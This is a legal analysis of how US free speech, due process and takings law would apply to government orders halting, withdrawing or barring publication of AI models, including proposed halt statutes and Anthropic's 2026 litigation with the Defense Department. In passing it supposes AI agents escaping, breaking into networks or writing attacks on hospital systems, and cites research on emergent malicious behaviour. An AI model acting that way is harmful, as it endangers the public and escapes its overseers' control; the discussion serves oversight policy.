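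A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a Minnesota court had used a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" publications to bar Jay Near from publishing his newspaper, which accused local officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, reasoning that officials who thought the articles false could sue for libel. It said prior restraints could be allowed in exceptional cases, such as an order against printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

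In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Court orders held up the Times for about two weeks. The Supreme Court then ruled, six to three, that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a restraint only if publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. A 5% chance that someone will misuse a model would not come close to that test. Several justices pointed out that Congress had not authorised such an order, an objection that a halt statute would remove.

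The government had more success in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and lets the government ask a court to stop its release. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred the article in March 1979. He reasoned that wrongly barring it would infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. The bar lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed much of the same information and the government dropped the case.

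No higher court reviewed that decision, so it is weak authority. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how US courts might treat an approval system for AI. Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint over a speculative danger, even an existential one. They also wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The Hugging Face intrusion now gives officials some evidence about hacking, though not about pathogens.

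### The *Freedman* safeguards

Governments can sometimes require approval before speech, if the procedure protects the speaker. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because an owner whose film the censors rejected had to start the lawsuit himself, with no assurance of a quick ruling. It required three safeguards:

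- The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the status quo.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

If Fable's answers were speech and these rules applied, the June order would have failed all of them, because it ran "until further notice", required Anthropic to apply for the licence, and involved no court. The 72-hour order proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation comes much closer to meeting them, because the government would have to sue to extend it. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would be harder to defend because the Act limits early court review.

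Congress could also borrow from *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), a case about secrecy orders that the FBI attaches to its demands for customer records. The federal appeals court in New York suggested that the FBI should have to go to court only if the recipient objects. It proposed about 10 days for the recipient to object, 30 for the government to file, and 60 for the court to decide. That would spare judges the uncontested cases, but 100 days is far too long to halt a public model.

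Mark and Scher think a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and court review could survive a challenge. They warn that an outright ban on development would come closer to a restraint that courts presume unlawful. An emergency halt order falls between the two. It covers one model for a limited time, but an official issues it without reviewing an application or applying a standard test.

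The government's best argument against applying *Freedman* is that its order is content-neutral, meaning that the reason for the order is unrelated to what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards for a content-neutral rule requiring permits for large events in parks.

### What might count as speech

Source code, the text that programmers write, has the strongest claim to free speech protection. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program that federal rules treated as a weapon. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that his source code was expressive and that the licensing rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley*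 (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati agreed that source code is protected, but said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

The free speech claim is weaker for a model's weights. Mark and Scher argue that nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and that weights instruct a machine rather than communicate with a person. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, on which the *Bernstein* panel expressed no view. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights so that other researchers can study them. It could also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the federal appeals court in New York treated a DVD-unlocking program as speech even in machine-readable form. But the same court upheld an order against posting that program because the order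 targeted what the program did.

A developer's training choices may resemble editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's decisions about which posts to show as expressive, though Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether that would hold if the company left the decisions to an AI tool. A developer that writes detailed rules on how its model should discuss politics has a decent argument that its training choices are expressive, but a developer has very little basis for that argument when it rewards a model for writing code that runs.

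A halt order doesn't dictate these choices, but its conditions for release might. Mark and Scher note that training for one purpose can have side effects, citing research in which teaching a model to write insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects. A required repair could therefore change what the model says about subjects no official mentioned.

Courts have barely considered whether a model's outputs are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, said she was not prepared to accept that argument at such an early stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to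 receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's outputs as the user's speech, not the model's. This seems right for an essay that a user requests and publishes, but it fits an agent badly. A command that disables a hospital's equipment is also text, but nobody writes it to inform or persuade a reader.

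Users can claim their own right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad, regardless of what rights its foreign authors had. A halted model's customers could make a similar claim without proving that the model is a speaker. They would still have to show that its answers are speech, which Judge Conway left undecided.

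### *TikTok v. Garland*

If a halt restricts speech, how closely a court examines it depends on whether the restriction is based on content. A content-based restriction normally faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than necessary. A content-neutral restriction faces intermediate scrutiny, which means the government must have an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

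In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that barred US companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. It found the law content-neutral because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, whatever they watched or posted. The government had also warned that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, which is closer to a concern about content. The Court did not have to rely on that reason because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over the data alone.

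The justices did not require Congress to choose the mildest measure that would work, and they deferred to its predictions about China. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote separately, welcomed the Court's decision not to consider the government's classified evidence and said that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. An official who expects a free speech challenge should therefore build a case strong enough to win on public evidence alone.

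A government that halts a model for breaking into computers could use much of this reasoning, because it would be objecting to the intrusion, not to any idea. But Congress passed the TikTok law about nine months before it took effect, and the courts ruled before the deadline. A halt order would come from one official and take effect at once, so a judge would have less reason to defer. TikTok could also have kept all its content by changing owners. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and depended on TikTok's size and a foreign adversary's control over it. The June order, which cited a concern about foreign military intelligence, fits that reasoning better than a halt based on safety alone would.

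### Retaliation and the supply chain designation

Officials may not use a lawful power to punish someone for protected speech. Anthropic has litigated this point since March 2026, in a dispute that predates the June order.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3.

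The government used two statutes against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* calls them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on its speech claim. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) required the company to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

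The government argued that Anthropic created the risk by refusing the contract term, and that it would have reached the same conclusion even if the company had kept quiet. Lin rejected this because the department had worked under similar restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a high security clearance, and because nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In its own memo, the department had also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

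Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported from the July hearing that government lawyers also called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". But Lin noted that they had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The same concession would weaken the government's position in a halt case, because an official can't explain singling out one company by pointing to a weakness that all its rivals share.

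Anthropic lost the other case. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second statute. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial harm against the military's need to manage its AI supply during an active conflict. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department acted on Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term", not its support for AI regulation. The majority accepted that the company's advocacy was protected.

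The majority also held that the department could give notice after the exclusion because the department had to move quickly. It said any mistake about timing was harmless because Anthropic had since objected and lost. If that reasoning stands, a developer that loses a later hearing may be unable to challenge the lack of an earlier one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, which she thought Congress had aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

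The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the rulings conflict less than the outcomes suggest. But they differ on whether speech or the contract dispute caused the government's actions. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

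Courts give the government extra leeway to manage its own employees and contractors, even when speech is involved. Lin held that this leeway did not apply to the measures against Anthropic because they reached far beyond the government's own purchases, and a government lawyer conceded that it covers only contractual relationships. A halt order regulates a company whether or not it sells to the government, so the leeway should not apply there either, and a developer challenging a halt would be in a stronger position on this point than Anthropic was.

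The D.C. Circuit's view of causation would still help the government. Commerce could argue that it acted in June because Anthropic allegedly refused to fix or withdraw Fable, just as Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic could point to the earlier dispute, the lack of stated reasons and the rival models that found the same flaws. The best evidence for either side would be how officials treated another developer's model with similar test results.

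### A training halt

An order that stops only training is the easiest to defend, because a pretraining run produces no answers for users to read and the order concerns how a company uses its computers. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state's reason for it was unrelated to the books.

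The developer would reply that training creates the means of speech, and could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. That argument would be strong if officials stopped a run because they expected the model to express political views they opposed, but it is weak if they stopped it because an agent had escaped. The order would be much harder to defend if it also barred the company's researchers from publishing a paper about the model.

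### A withdrawal from public use

The free speech risk in ordering a public model withdrawn depends on the reason for the order. If the model's agents are breaking into networks, the government can rely on *Arcara* and *TikTok*. If the model tells users how to make a pathogen, the danger comes from what the text communicates, and a court could well apply strict scrutiny.

The government can sometimes pass that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let Congress forbid Americans to train foreign terrorist groups in peaceful skills such as using international law. Mark and Scher cite the case as evidence that a carefully targeted limit on weapons information could survive.

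Withdrawing a model entirely is poorly targeted, however, because stopping one kind of answer also stops the model from translating letters and explaining tax forms. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media because it blocked far more speech than was necessary to protect children. Users of a halted model have other chatbots, so they lose less than someone barred from all social media. But the government should explain why it could not block only the dangerous answers.

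### A ban on publishing weights

A ban on publishing weights is the most vulnerable of the three orders to a free speech challenge, because it forbids someone to release information to the public. If weights are speech, the ban resembles the order the government sought in the Pentagon Papers case, and an academic laboratory that publishes its models for study would make a sympathetic plaintiff. The government's main defense would be that weights are not speech, or that, as in *Corley*, it is regulating what they do rather than what they express.

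The government also has an unusually good argument for a short delay before a file is published, because *Freedman* allows a brief restraint that preserves the status quo. Withdrawing a model that is already public would change the status quo. Publication is also permanent. In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), a company wanted to post files for 3D-printed guns while it challenged federal export rules. The federal appeals court in New Orleans refused to let it, partly because the files would stay online even if the company later lost. The court did not decide whether the files were speech.

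That argument no longer holds once copies are in circulation. A ban would then bind only the publisher before the court while others supplied the same thing, as happened with the judge's order against The Progressive.

### Drafting to reduce the risk

A statute should define the danger by what a model can do and the harm that would follow. It should bar officials from considering opinions expressed in the model's output or the developer's public statements. It should also expressly leave the developer free to publish research, discuss the model and criticise the order. If part of a paper would help someone build a weapon, the government should have to seek a separate court order against that part.

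Congress could allow a 14-day hold on unpublished weights and require the government to sue within the first three days. The hold would expire unless a judge extended it, and the government would have the burden of proof throughout. An order withdrawing a public model should explain why blocking only the dangerous function would not work.

To guard against retaliation, the official should list other models with similar results. If the order doesn't cover them, it should explain why. An official who is negotiating a contract with the developer should not sign the order.

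The conditions for lifting a halt need the same care. They should address the hazard, for example by requiring that the model no longer write working attacks on hospital networks. Requiring the model to be "responsible" or "unbiased" would let officials bargain over what it says.

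## Time limits, expiry and prompt review

When a statute allows a halt before a hearing, due process still limits how long the government can make the developer wait for one. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about suspended high school students, the U.S. Supreme Court let schools remove a dangerous student at once but required a hearing "as soon as practicable". Two later cases, about a racehorse trainer and a banker, show how long the government can take.

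### *Barchi* and *Mallen*

John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. In June 1976 his horse Be Alert finished second in a race, and two days later officials told him that a urine test had found a drug in the horse. He said he was innocent and passed two lie-detector tests, but officials suspended his licence for 15 days. He could ask for a hearing after he was suspended, but state law set no deadline for holding one. The racing board then had up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, and the suspension stayed in force in the meantime.

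In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a harness racing trainer before a hearing. An expert's positive drug test on Barchi's horse gave the state probable cause, even though nobody had yet challenged the expert. But the suspension was still unlawful, because the state had not assured him a prompt hearing afterward that would finish "without appreciable delay". He would as likely as not have served all 15 days before the state had to prove its case, and the state gave no reason for needing the delay. Four justices added that even a short suspension can do permanent harm, since horse owners switch to another trainer and often stay there. A halted AI developer could argue that it would lose customers in the same way.

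In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the justices unanimously accepted a wait of up to 90 days. The corporation, which insures bank deposits, had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to it. The law allowed 30 days from his request to hold a hearing and 60 more to decide. To judge whether a delay is too long, the Court considered three things:

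- how important the private interest is, and how much the delay harms it
- the government's reason for the delay
- how likely it is that the first decision was wrong

The biggest difference was that a grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause in Mallen's case. His suspension was therefore unlikely to be baseless, and the indictment had already damaged his reputation. In Barchi's case, the only finding came from the racing authorities. Barchi's suspension was fixed at 15 days and could end before he got a hearing. Mallen's would last until his criminal case ended, so a hearing within 90 days could still help him. The Court thought a rushed decision might even hurt Mallen, because an agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place.

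An AI halt resembles *Barchi* in that no outside body has checked the official's decision, and customers learn from the order itself that the model is considered dangerous. It resembles *Mallen* in that the evidence is complex and a careful decision takes time. A legislature that wants to allow a longer wait could require an independent check like the grand jury's in *Mallen*, such as a judge's finding of probable cause within the first few days.

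Mallen also complained that he had no guaranteed right to present witnesses. The Court rejected this partly because he had sued before asking the hearing officer to hear any. A developer that wants its engineers to testify should therefore ask in writing and explain what their testimony would add.

### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model, a provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The provisional order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the decision, whichever comes first, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.

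Counting the day of service as day 0, this gives the following dates:

| Developer applies | Decision due by | Order lapses by, without a final order |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 |
| Day 5 | Day 35 | Day 42 |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 |
| Never | No hearing | Day 45 |

A developer that uses its full 10 days to prepare may wait 40 days for a decision on an order that lasts 45 days. Applying on day 1 brings the decision forward, but the developer may have to argue its case before finishing its own tests.

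If the Secretary misses the 30-day deadline, the seven-day countdown never starts, and the provisional order continues until day 45. But the Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the hearing application and while the provisional order is still in force. If the Secretary has not decided the application by day 45, the halt ends and no final order can replace it. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

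A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time. A final order issued on day 45 would lapse on day 135 without renewal, and three full renewals would extend the halt to day 405.

The developer can also apply to have an order lifted, in whole or in part, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. A developer that has repaired the flaw should use this route because it is quicker than the hearing. But after one refusal, the Secretary can summarily reject another application unless it rests substantially on facts that are new or were not reasonably available before. A developer that applies on day 1 with a weak case could therefore find it harder to raise the same points later.

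Under the cases above, this calendar would probably survive a challenge to the statute as a whole. The developer is entitled to a decision before the provisional order expires, a guarantee Barchi lacked, and 40 days is less than half of what the Court accepted in *Mallen*. A challenge to a particular order would have a better chance. If the dispute concerned only one test that an evaluator could repeat in an afternoon, the Secretary would have trouble explaining why the decision took 30 days.

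### What the hearing decides

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill doesn't define. Federal procurement rules use the same words for suspending a contractor temporarily, and define them as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that something happened. Those rules generally require a preponderance of the evidence to bar a contractor for longer. If a court adopted the procurement definition, the Secretary could win the hearing with little more than probable cause and then halt the model for another 90 days.

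The hearing also comes too early to examine everything that supports a final order. It concerns the provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination without a technical assessment. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the final order needs an assessment that applies them, but government testers could finish it after the hearing, so the developer might first see it attached to the final order. The bill does not require another hearing then or at any renewal.

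Congress could fix this by requiring the government to give the developer the assessment at least a week before a final order and let the developer respond. Each renewal should require a new hearing where the government has to prove its case by a preponderance of current evidence.

Another weakness is that the Secretary both halts the model and rules on whether the halt was justified. The Secretary can appoint a hearing officer to conduct the hearing but still makes the decision.

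### The bar on early court review

No court may review, suspend or stay a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The developer can then challenge both orders in the federal trial court in Washington. If the Secretary never issues a final order, the bar on review stays in place, so a Secretary who expected to lose in court could let the halt lapse on day 45, and no judge would ordinarily rule on it. Courts sometimes hear disputes about orders that have already expired, as they did in the Ralls wind farm case, but that practice does not allow them to review an order when Congress has removed their power to do so.

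The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue on day 1 that the wait for a hearing is too long. It might not have to use the hearing procedure first. Barchi sued without using the procedure available to him, and the Court allowed it because he was challenging the procedure itself.

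It is less clear whether the exception covers a claim that a particular order punished the developer for its speech. The government would argue that such a claim challenges the order, not the section. The developer could cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court said that Congress must be clear if it wants to prevent courts from hearing constitutional claims. Because retaliation is one of the most likely abuses of a halt power, Congress should explicitly include retaliation claims in the exception.

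There is a reasonable case for the bar. A judge asked to lift a halt on the second day would have to decide on partial evidence, perhaps while investigators were still reading the logs. If the judge wrongly let the model run, the harm might be permanent, whereas a mistaken provisional order ends within 45 days. A lawsuit would also take time from the officials and engineers trying to contain the danger.

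But the whole dispute could be over within those 45 days. The June 2026 restrictions lasted 18 days, so under this rule Anthropic could not have got an ordinary ruling on a similar order before it ended. A company could ask a judge for a stay, but the judge could hear the company within a week, find that the government had probable cause, and leave the order in place.

When a developer sues over a final order, the court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as it can. The lawsuit does not suspend the halt. The court can set the order aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not ...". Judges ask whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence, explained the decision and followed the statute, but they do not decide for themselves whether the model is dangerous. A court might set aside an order if the Secretary refused without explanation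 to consider tests of rival models, but it would normally uphold a reasoned choice between two competent evaluators.

That deference makes more sense after a full and independent hearing than after one the Secretary controls. As the bill stands, a developer could lose its model for months without anyone outside the Commerce Department deciding whether the evidence was right.

### Temporary orders against banks

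Congress lets banks challenge even emergency orders in court immediately. Under the statute, as reproduced by the Federal Reserve, a banking agency can order a bank to stop a practice that is likely to cause insolvency or otherwise harm depositors before ordinary proceedings finish. The order takes effect when the bank is served. The bank then has 10 days to ask a federal trial court, near its head office or in Washington, to suspend or limit the order while those proceedings continue.

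The agency must also serve formal charges and set a hearing 30 to 60 days later, unless it sets an earlier or later date at the bank's request. Once the case is ready for a final decision, the agency has up to 90 days to issue one. A bank can therefore wait much longer than an AI developer for the agency's decision, and the temporary order against it has no fixed expiry date. However, a judge can intervene in the first two weeks.

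The rules for suspended bank officials suggest that Congress thinks early court review matters most when nobody outside the agency has examined the case. An official whom the agency suspends on its own charges has 10 days to ask a judge for a stay. The statute does not give that option to an official suspended because of an indictment, like Mallen, whose case a grand jury or prosecutor has already examined. An AI developer halted on the Secretary's word alone is in the same position as the official suspended on the agency's own charges.

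Congress has also given the 10-day route to companies regulated by a federal housing-finance agency, and a similar provision covers lenders in the Farm Credit System, according to statutory texts on GovInfo. The FRONTIER Act could copy it. To address the worry about hasty stays, Congress could tell the judge to leave the order in force unless the government lacks probable cause or a narrower restriction would clearly be enough.

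### Review under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, the other House of Representatives bill, gives a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a request not decided by then counts as refused. The company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

The 48 hours include weekends. If an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, as Lutnick's June letter did, the company would have to file by 5:21 p.m. on Sunday. The Secretary would have either answered or failed to answer by the following Friday. The bill does not expressly require the company to wait for an answer before going to court, so it could probably file both petitions on the first day.

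Counting silence as refusal keeps the department from delaying a lawsuit by never replying, but it lets the Secretary refuse without reading the petition. The bill does not require a hearing, disclosure of the evidence, or reasons for the refusal. It also does not specify how closely the court should examine the order. Appeals judges normally work from the agency's record and do not hear witnesses. After a silent refusal, that record might contain little more than the order and the company's objections. The judges could send the case back for an explanation, which would take more time.

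The larger problem is that an order has no expiry date, so it can outlast the company's right to challenge it in court. Suppose a company repairs its model on day 90. Its 48-hour and 60-day periods have passed, and the bill has no procedure for asking the department to lift the order. The company could write to the Secretary and sue if the department refused or ignored the request, but it would have to find a basis for that suit in general administrative law. A 30-day expiry date with a new right of review at each renewal would solve this.

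| | FRONTIER Act, provisional order | AI Kill Switch Act | Temporary bank order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to seek agency review | 10 days | 48 hours | Agency must schedule a hearing |
| Agency decision | Within 30 days of the application | Within 5 days, or silence | Within 90 days of the case being ready |
| Earliest ordinary court review | After a final order, if there is one | Probably at once | At once |
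| Deadline for going to court | None stated | 60 days | 10 days |
| Expiry | Day 45 at the latest | None | End of the proceedings |

### How renewal can defeat a time limit

A short expiry date does little if officials can keep issuing the same order. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978) concerned a law that let the commission suspend trading in a stock, without notice or a hearing, "for a period not exceeding ten days". The commission suspected manipulation of Canadian Javelin's shares and issued 37 orders in a row, which stopped trading from April 1975 to May 1976. An earlier series had lasted more than a year.

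Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, sued and argued the case himself. The commission replied that the 10 days limited each order and that it decided each time whether the public interest required another. According to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript of the oral argument, a justice asked the commission's lawyer what would happen if a court upheld the second order and 18 more followed. The Court ruled that 10 days was the maximum for any single set of circumstances. It saw the power as a way to keep the situation from changing while the commission prepared a slower remedy, such as an injunction.

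Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, wrote that each new decision had meant little, as almost every public notice repeated the same standard sentence. The commission had told a court that it would give Sloan a hearing, but did not hold one when he asked. When it finally agreed to one, it required him to state under oath why its conclusions were wrong, without telling him what they were. In the most extreme case, it had suspended trading in a stock for 13 years.

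The FRONTIER Act's ban on repeated provisional orders follows the rule in *Sloan*. The Secretary might still try to evade the ban by treating a new test of the same model as a material change in the facts. A court should ask whether the test revealed a different danger or only confirmed the old one.

The FRONTIER Act does, however, authorise extensions of final orders, whereas the Court ruled against the commission in *Sloan* because Congress had not clearly authorised extensions. A developer therefore could not use *Sloan* to get a tenth renewal struck down merely because of the number. The bill does require more than the commission provided, since the Secretary must give written reasons and publish each renewal with any necessary redactions, and the renewal can be challenged in court. But the Secretary could still copy most of the previous finding, and a deferential court might accept the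 copy if nothing had changed.

Sometimes the danger will remain because the developer has not repaired the model, and a halt should not end just because time has passed. By the end of a second full renewal, however, the halt would have lasted more than ten months, which is too long for a stopgap. Congress could require the Secretary to get a judge's approval for any further extension, with the burden of proof on the government.

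### How to recognise real review

Someone judging a halt power should first compare when the order expires with when the reviewer has to rule. If the order can expire first, hearings and appeals are mostly a formality, as they were for Barchi. It also matters what happens when officials miss a deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act the halt eventually ends, but under the Kill Switch Act the company loses its petition.

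The reviewer should be able to rule against the official who signed the order without risking their own job. The reviewer should also be able to narrow the order, since one who can only keep or cancel a halt will often keep a halt that is too broad. The developer needs to see the evidence in time to answer it, including the results of any test finished after the order took effect.

Once a few orders have been issued, their record will show more than the statute does about how well review works. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to Congress at least twice a year listing every order, renewal and hearing outcome. If officials never lift or narrow an order after a hearing, they may have chosen their cases well, or the hearings may be a formality. Readers can tell which by comparing the written decisions with the developers' arguments. A decision from a serious hearing addresses the developer's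 best evidence, such as a failed attempt to reproduce the attack, and explains why it was not enough. Renewals that repeat the same wording after the developer has changed its safeguards suggest that the review is a formality.

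## Compensation for mistaken halts

A developer that proves a halt was a mistake can get its model back, but under current law it would probably not recover the money it lost. A court that sets aside an agency's order under the Administrative Procedure Act cannot award damages, and neither House bill provides for compensation. To recover its losses, the developer would have to argue that the halt was a taking (a seizure or regulation of private property for which the Constitution requires payment) or that officials were negligent.

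In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago's inspectors destroy poultry without a hearing, relying on the owner's right to sue the inspectors afterwards. Since 1988, someone harmed by a federal employee's negligence at work has had to sue the United States instead of the employee, and the government has kept defences that would defeat most claims over a halt.

### Temporary stops and takings

The government generally has to pay when it takes physical possession of property for a public purpose, even for a short period. For example, it had to pay the owner of a coal mine it took over during the Second World War. An order to stop using property is different. In 1942 the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines so that skilled miners would work elsewhere. The owners won compensation in a lower court, but the Supreme Court reversed the award in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co*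 (1958). A halt that leaves the weights and chips with the developer resembles the gold mine order. A developer would have a better claim if guards occupied its data centre, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would allow.

For most regulations, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal:

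- the economic effect on the owner
- how far the action upsets the reasonable expectations on which the owner invested
- the character of the action, e.g., whether it protects public safety or singles out one owner

A developer could prove that its model was harmless and still lose a takings claim, because the list does not include whether the government was right.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court applied this approach to temporary stops. A regional agency had banned most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a development plan. Owners of vacant lots said the agency automatically owed them compensation for the time they could not use their land. The Court disagreed, six to three, because land recovers its value when a ban ends. It also feared that paying for every pause would make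 officials rush their decisions or give up pauses. But it said a ban lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

An AI developer could argue that a model is unlike land. The trial court found that Tahoe owners waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, so a 32-month delay made little difference to most of them. A frontier model might have a year before a better one replaces it. The Court also thought a general ban was less likely to single out particular owners, whereas a halt order usually names one company.

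Even so, a 30-day halt would use only about 8% of a model's 12-month commercial life, and courts have rejected claims over larger losses. A developer would have a better case after several 90-day renewals under the FRONTIER Act. The Tahoe owners wanted the Court to treat a series of bans as one long ban, but the Court did not consider that argument, so developers could still make it.

### Property that is worthless or dangerous

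The government must sometimes pay compensation without a court weighing any factors. David Lucas bought two beachfront lots for $975,000, and South Carolina later barred him from building houses on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation removing all economically beneficial use of land requires compensation, unless the owner never had a right to that use. For example, a state could order the removal of a nuclear plant that sits on an earthquake fault without compensating its owner.

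The government would compare a dangerous model to the nuclear plant. That comparison fails if the model was safe, because the Court said a state needs more than its own declaration that a use is harmful. The Court also said that letting similar owners continue the same use is evidence that the use was lawful, so Anthropic could have cited rival models here too.

But the *Lucas* rule covers land. The Court warned that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only profitable use is sale or manufacture for sale. A footnote in the opinion adds that governments have not been held liable for destroying property in cases of "actual necessity", such as to stop a fire from spreading. An official who erased weights during a real emergency would rely on that exception.

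### Rose Acre's eggs

The closest precedent for a safety halt is the Federal Circuit's decision in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009). In 1990 the Department of Agriculture issued emergency salmonella rules that took effect immediately. Officials traced outbreaks that sickened more than 400 people to three of Rose Acre's farms, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Uneasy over eggs*. For 25 months the company could not sell shell eggs from some of its hen houses and had to send the eggs for pasteurisation, at a lower price.

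The trial court thought the government's testing methods were ineffective and awarded Rose Acre about $5.4 million, plus interest and costs. The Federal Circuit reversed. Rose Acre had diverted about 43% of the three farms' eggs, at a loss of roughly 10% of their value, and the court did not consider that severe. It gave more weight to protecting public health. It also held that courts should not ask whether a rule works in a takings case, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 2005 that this question belongs under due process.

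The trial court had emphasised a 219% fall in profit, but the Federal Circuit preferred to measure the fall in the eggs' value, because the percentage fall in profit depends on how large the profit was originally. If a product costs $3 to make and sells for $3.02, a two-cent price cut eliminates all the profit but less than 1% of the value. An AI company that sells a model at a loss would have no profit to measure against. The Federal Circuit added that indirect business losses are generally not compensable, so a developer could not expect payment for customers who never came back.

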